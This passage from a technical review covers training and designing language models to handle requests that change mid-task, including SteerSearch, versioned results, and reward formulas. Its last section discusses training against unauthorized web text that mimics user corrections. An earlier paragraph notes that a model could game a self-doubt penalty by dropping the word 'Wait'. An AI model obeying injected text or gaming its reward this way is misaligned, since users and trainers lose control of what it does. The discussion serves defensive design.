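*Richard* (Chen, 2026) describes a more cautious approach for a voice assistant that runs long tasks in the background. If the user revises a request during a run, the assistant records the revision but finishes the current attempt under the old version. It starts an attempt with the new version only after the user confirms. Each result is labelled with the version of the request that produced it, so the user can tell whether a revision has taken effect. Using a single version for each attempt also avoids results that mix the old and new requests.

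If both attempts take T tokens, waiting uses 2T in total. For T = 10,000, that is 20,000 tokens, which is 1,000 more than stopping and starting again at X = 0.9 and 9,000 more than doing so at X = 0.1. Waiting is therefore reasonable late in a run, especially if the old result is still useful, but it is a poor choice if the current attempt is about to do something the revision was meant to prevent.

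Chen tested the version records with a simple program in place of an AI model, and they worked as intended. Two runs of a real programming request produced no files, because one failed with an upstream error and Chen stopped the other after more than twelve minutes. The argument for waiting is therefore that it gives the user clearer control, since these tests don't show that it improves answers.

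### A decision rule

These results come from different models and kinds of task, so a developer should treat the following rule as a starting point and test it on the intended system.

1. **Hold anything that can't be undone.** When an update arrives, the software should pause purchases, messages and deletions until the agent has checked them against the new request. If an earlier action already conflicts with it, the agent should tell the user and repair what it can.
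2. **Find out what depends on the changed item.** If a substitution or a single edit is enough, restate the request and continue. If most of the work depends on it, start again. In between, go back to the last point that is still valid.
3. **Allow for how well the model handles late updates.** If its accuracy after late updates is close to its full-information baseline, follow step 2. If it is much lower, start new reasoning even for a small change, but pass on whatever still holds, such as the formula for the grid paths or the pages open in the browser.
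4. **Limit how long the model may continue.** In *When Users Change Their Mind*, when an update turned a success into a failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took about 22 more actions on average than in the matching run without the update. An agent that passes a set number of actions, or fails a check, should start again from the restated request.

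## Training and design for tasks that change

Restating or restarting the task is a workaround for a model that handles updates badly. Training could instead teach the model to switch to the new task on its own.

### What fixed questions teach

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the behavior that earned a reward more likely. For reasoning models, the reward usually depends on whether the final answer is correct. If the question never changes during a run, a model that would ignore an update behaves the same as one that would follow it. Both earn the same reward, so training can't favor either tendency.

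Thakur and colleagues measured the effect of such training with Search-R1, which keeps the question fixed throughout. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on ordinary questions from 27.3% to 44.0%, but lowered its score from 21.8% to 15.1% when new user messages changed the question during the search. The second score fell even though the model's training had begun with some examples of redirected searches. The 3B and 14B versions and Qwen3-4B improved on both tests, so training on fixed questions doesn't always have this effect.

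### Answer-target anchoring

Thakur and colleagues call the main failure answer-target anchoring, in which the model finds the evidence for the new question but still answers an earlier one. In their example, a user asks which basketball team Louis Dunbar played for, and the model finds the Harlem Globetrotters. The user then asks how many countries that team has played in. The model has to remember the team, because the new question depends on it, but the answer should now be a number. An anchored model may look up the countries and still answer "Harlem Globetrotters".

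A trace from Qwen2.5-3B shows this. The user asks who released the album *Unapologetic*, then which Eminem album includes vocals from that singer. After Search-R1 training, the model searches for Eminem albums with Rihanna, reads the results and answers "Rihanna".

After training with SteerSearch, the method Thakur and colleagues propose, the model switches to the new question and answers "The Marshall Mathers LP 2", which matches the reference answer. But it supports this answer with the false claim that "Love the Way You Lie" is on that album. The song is on *Recovery*, which would also have been a correct answer because Rihanna sings on both albums.

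### Training with injected questions

SteerSearch changes the question during the training run:

1. The model receives the first question in a chain and starts to reason and search.
2. After a random number of steps, from one to five, the software adds the next question as a user message. The earlier reasoning and search results stay in the text.
3. If the model answers before the chain is complete, the software deletes that answer and the reasoning attached to it, and excludes both from training.
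4. After the last question, the model has up to four steps to answer. The main reward depends only on this final answer.

The random timing prevents the model from learning that messages arrive after a fixed number of searches. Without the deletions, it could learn to stop at the first question it can answer. Of the 40,000 training examples, 24,000 contain injected questions and 16,000 don't, so the model also learns to work without interruptions.

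### A reward for turning to the new question

Thakur and colleagues tested an additional reward for reasoning that moves closer in meaning to the new question, because a wrong final answer doesn't show whether the model ignored that question or failed to solve it. A separate model converts each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists measures how close the texts are in meaning.

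Let $h$ be a block of reasoning written after a new question. Let $p$ be all the user's messages including the new question, and $n$ the messages before it. The difference for one block is

$$\Delta(h) = \text{sim}(h,p) - \text{sim}(h,n).$$

The software averages this over all the blocks $H$ it scores, multiplies by a scaling factor $\lambda$ and applies the function tanh, which keeps the result between −1 and 1:

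$$r = \tanh\left(\lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} \Delta(h)\right).$$

Suppose the model writes two blocks after the question about countries, and $\lambda$ is 10. These similarities are invented:

| Reasoning block | Similarity to the new context | Similarity to the old context | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans a search for the countries | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Reads a page about the team's tours | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.04 |

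The average difference is 0.06. Multiplying by 10 gives 0.6, and tanh(0.6) is about 0.54. Training adds a tenth of this, 0.054, to the reward for the final answer. If the model had kept reasoning about which team Dunbar played for, with an average difference of −0.06, training would have subtracted 0.054. If the reward for a correct final answer is 1, this adjustment is small in comparison.

This measure works for a switch from a team to a number of countries, but it would probably work badly for the correction in the jury example. Texts about scores from 0 to y and scores from 1 to y mean almost the same thing, so the difference would be close to zero. A model in self-doubt might even receive the reward, because it quotes the correction while arguing against it.

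### Results against Search-R1

The benchmark contains 22,518 questions from four existing datasets, each turned into a chain of two to five questions. The table shows how often the final answer matched the reference exactly.

| Model | Untrained | Search-R1 | SteerSearch | SteerSearch with the additional reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.8% | 11.1% | 31.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.7% | 36.6% | 44.6% | 45.1% |
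| Gemma3-4B | Not reported | 23.0% | 31.7% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.8% | 15.1% | 43.0% | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.8% | 35.0% | 43.6% | Not reported |

With Qwen2.5-3B, SteerSearch's gain over Search-R1 is much larger than the variation between training runs. Over three runs, SteerSearch averaged 34.5% and Search-R1 averaged 13.3%, with standard deviations of about three points.

The evidence for the additional reward is weaker. Both 39.6% and 45.1% come from single runs, and Thakur and colleagues chose this version of the reward because it did best on the benchmark. All six versions they tried raised Qwen2.5-3B's score, but five lowered Qwen3-4B's. For Qwen3-4B, the reward also increased training time from 29.4 to 48.9 hours, which is a lot of extra training for a gain of half a point.

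Learning to switch didn't make the models worse at ordinary questions. Across seven datasets, Qwen2.5-3B scored 40.5% with Search-R1 and 42.2% with SteerSearch, and Qwen3-4B scored 47.2% with Search-R1 and 47.3% with SteerSearch.

Four of those datasets are the ones behind the benchmark, so they also provide a full-information baseline. Averaged over these four, the scores are:

| Model and training | Original question, no interruption | Chain of questions during the search |
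|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Search-R1 | 33.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SteerSearch | 36.1% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, Search-R1 | 41.5% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, SteerSearch | 42.3% | 44.6% |

SteerSearch closed most of the gap for the weaker model. Qwen3-4B started with a gap of only five points, and after SteerSearch it did better with the interruptions than without them. This is possible because the injected questions also break a hard problem into easier steps.

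SteerSearch also helped on about 200 conversations written by people, though both models still failed on most of them. Each conversation had 10 to 16 turns, and the researchers injected every turn after the first while the model was working. GPT-5.5 judged 11.9% of Qwen2.5-3B's final answers correct after Search-R1 training and 25.9% after SteerSearch. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 6.4% and 30.2%.

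### Where the gain comes from

When Thakur and colleagues asked only the first question in each chain, the two training methods scored similarly, with 55.4% and 58.8% for Qwen2.5-3B, and 62.0% and 63.1% for Qwen3-4B. SteerSearch's advantage therefore doesn't come mainly from better searching.

The improvement doesn't come entirely from handling interruptions either. When Qwen2.5-3B received the whole chain at the start, it scored 16.5% after Search-R1 training and 30.6% after SteerSearch. That gap of 14 points compares with 20 when the questions arrived during the search. Much of what this model learned seems to be how to tell which of several questions to answer. For Qwen3-4B, the gap was 4.4 points with the whole chain at the start and 8.0 with interruptions.

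The researchers then retrained Search-R1 on the same chains, but gave it all the questions at the start. This version reached 17.3% on the interrupted test with Qwen2.5-3B and 34.3% with Qwen3-4B, still at least ten points below SteerSearch. Models therefore seem to learn something from receiving questions during a search that they don't learn from receiving the same questions all at once.

Premature answers did more harm than unfinished reasoning. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 44.6% to 42.6% when the software deleted the answers but kept the reasoning attached to them, and to 37.1% when it kept both. In a product such as ChatGPT, where an answer can start to appear while the model is still working, a developer may not be able to delete what the user has already read. The model could instead mark the early answer as superseded, though the experiment didn't test this.

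### Follow-up questions and corrections

Unlike the updates in the jury and triangle problems, the injected questions rarely make earlier work false. For example, the Globetrotters are still Dunbar's team after the user asks about countries. The instructions for writing the benchmark require each chain to lead to the original question's answer, with each step retrieving something new. One of the ten styles of injected question is called "user correction", but in that style the user realizes that another fact has to be looked up first. The instructions for one type of training chain discourage phrases such as "I mean".

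SteerSearch therefore teaches a model to keep its earlier findings when it changes its answer. After a correction, however, the model must discard some of those findings. For example, if it is told that scores run from 1 to y, it must discard the count of y + 1 and everything it derived from that count. To teach this, the training data would need updates that invalidate some earlier results but not others, with a final answer that is correct only if the model distinguishes between them properly.

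### Feedback when a model shows doubt

Conjunction-Guided Intervention, the method in *Intervene When It Doubts*, trains a model to use outside feedback given when it hesitates. *Beyond Model Scaling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed results for what appears to be an earlier version. When the model writes a word such as "wait", the software pauses it. A person or another language model judges whether the reasoning is sound and whether it has reached an answer, then inserts feedback between tags. The feedback may be an instruction to continue, stop, change direction or repair a step.

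Wang and colleagues used a 7B model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning traces. These are its scores on AIME 2024:

| Setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 40.0% |
| Feedback, but no training to use it | 33.8% |
| Feedback, after training on examples | 63.3% |
| Feedback, after reinforcement learning | 73.9% |

The feedback came from Qwen2.5-72B, which solved only 16.7% of the problems alone, so it probably wasn't just supplying the answers. Until the model receiving this feedback was trained, it did worse with feedback than without it. Useful text in the middle of a reasoning trace can evidently hinder a model that has never been trained with such text.

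This may also apply to updates, but the experiment can't confirm it because the task never changed. Accuracy was also higher with feedback from a stronger evaluator (76.6%) than from a weaker one (63.3%). A model that relies on inserted text benefits when the evaluator is reliable, but it may also follow bad advice.

*InT* (Yang et al., 2026) has the model itself find the first error in a failed solution and write a single step to replace it. It then trains the model on the solution up to the error, followed by the new step. With reinforcement learning afterwards, this improved a 4B model's accuracy by nearly 14% on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems. The task stays the same here too, but a developer could build similar training examples for updates by joining the reasoning before the update, the update itself, and a step that revises the affected result.

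### Reading, thinking and writing at once

*Asynchronous Reasoning* changes the software without training the model further. An ordinary reasoning model reads, thinks and then answers. Yakushev and colleagues' software keeps the user's input, the private reasoning and the public answer as three separate streams, any of which can grow while the model is working.

The model processes each token once, but the software presents the tokens in two orders. It puts the unfinished answer before the reasoning when the model should continue reasoning, and after it when the model should continue the answer. This works because a language model gets the order of tokens from position information, which the software can change without reprocessing the text. At every paragraph break, or after 20 tokens of reasoning, the software prompts the model to judge whether its reasoning is still ahead of its answer.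 If "no" is more likely than "yes", the software pauses the answer.

On AIME 2025, this cut the time a Qwen3-32B user would wait in silence from 1,915 seconds to 486, but accuracy fell from 53% to 49%.

Yakushev and colleagues tested the method on updates that change the answer. On their two-part MATH-500 problems, models given only the first part scored below 5%. For 473 of the 500 problems, the researchers kept ones that Qwen3-32B failed with the first part alone but solved with both. They chose or revised the rest by hand. Nearly all the updates are therefore needed to solve the problems, but the results combine missing details with corrections, so they can't show how well the method handles corrections alone.

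Accuracy depended on both when the second part arrived and where the software put it. Accuracy dropped sharply if the new text wasn't added to the prompt. For late messages, adding the text to the prompt, the reasoning and the answer worked best. Using a short notice that new input had arrived, instead of the full new text, in the reasoning and answer worked less well. Wu and colleagues inserted their updates into the reasoning trace or sent them as a new user message, but left the original prompt unchanged. A developer who controls the software could try adding the correction to the original prompt as well.

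Letting a model start its answer before it finishes reasoning creates a new risk. In safety tests, the answer sometimes included harmful details before the reasoning could prevent it. A user who changes a travel date might also have already heard a price for the old one. Yakushev and colleagues recommend showing that the output is provisional, letting users undo it, and recording when a late message changes the plan. The method also needs direct control of how the model stores and orders its text, which an ordinary API doesn't provide.

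### Training on simulated updates

Wu and colleagues propose training models on simulated interruptions, including updates. The model would earn a reward for a correct answer and a penalty for reasoning leakage, panic or self-doubt. They didn't try this themselves. One way to write the reward is

$$R = C - \alpha L - \beta P - \gamma D,$$

where $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $L$, $P$ and $D$ measure the three failures, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the size of the penalties.

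Leakage and panic are fairly easy to measure from the length of the answer and the remaining reasoning. Self-doubt is harder to measure because a classifier has to recognize it in the text. A model could avoid a penalty for self-doubt by not writing "Wait" while still using the old value. It might also stop questioning its own mistakes, a habit that helps when the task hasn't changed.

The penalty for self-doubt may not be needed, because a model that returns to the old task out of doubt answers incorrectly and already loses the reward for correctness. The penalty mainly affects runs in which the model questions the update, then accepts it and answers correctly. A sensible approach is to train without the penalty first and add it only if the model still rejects genuine updates.

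The $p' + u = p$ construction could supply training problems with little work, since the answer to $p$ is already known. But the published benchmark problems should stay out of the training set, or they will no longer be useful for testing. Generating new problems would also stop the model from learning to guess which well-known problem an update leads back to.

### Avoiding a model that accepts every correction

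If every simulated update is genuine, the easiest way to earn the reward is to accept every message. Suppose a model always solves the version of the task it decides to follow. In this invented example, the careful model accepts 95% of genuine updates and rejects 95% of unauthorized ones:

| Behavior | Correct if all updates are genuine | Correct if 30% are unauthorized |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every message | 100% | 70% |
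| Checks who sent it | 95% | 95% |

Training only on genuine updates would push the careful model toward accepting every message. SteerSearch has this weakness because its last message always determines the correct answer. The 16,000 examples without injected questions don't help, since they contain no messages to reject. Thakur and colleagues warn that a model trained to follow new goals needs safeguards against unsafe requests.

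A better training set would include several kinds of message:

- **Genuine corrections from the user.** The reward goes to the new answer.
- **The same words on a web page or in other unauthorized text.** The reward goes to the original answer. Keeping the wording identical forces the model to use the source.
- **Genuine messages that leave the answer unchanged.** These prevent the model from learning that its earlier answer is always wrong after an interruption.
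- **Corrections with an obvious mistake,** such as a meeting on February 30. The reward goes to asking the user.

The unauthorized messages matter most for trust because they are the only listed cases in which a model is penalized for following a plausible change.

The training text should also omit the prompt guidance's claim that the model has verified the sender. Otherwise, the model may learn to trust that claim instead of the source.
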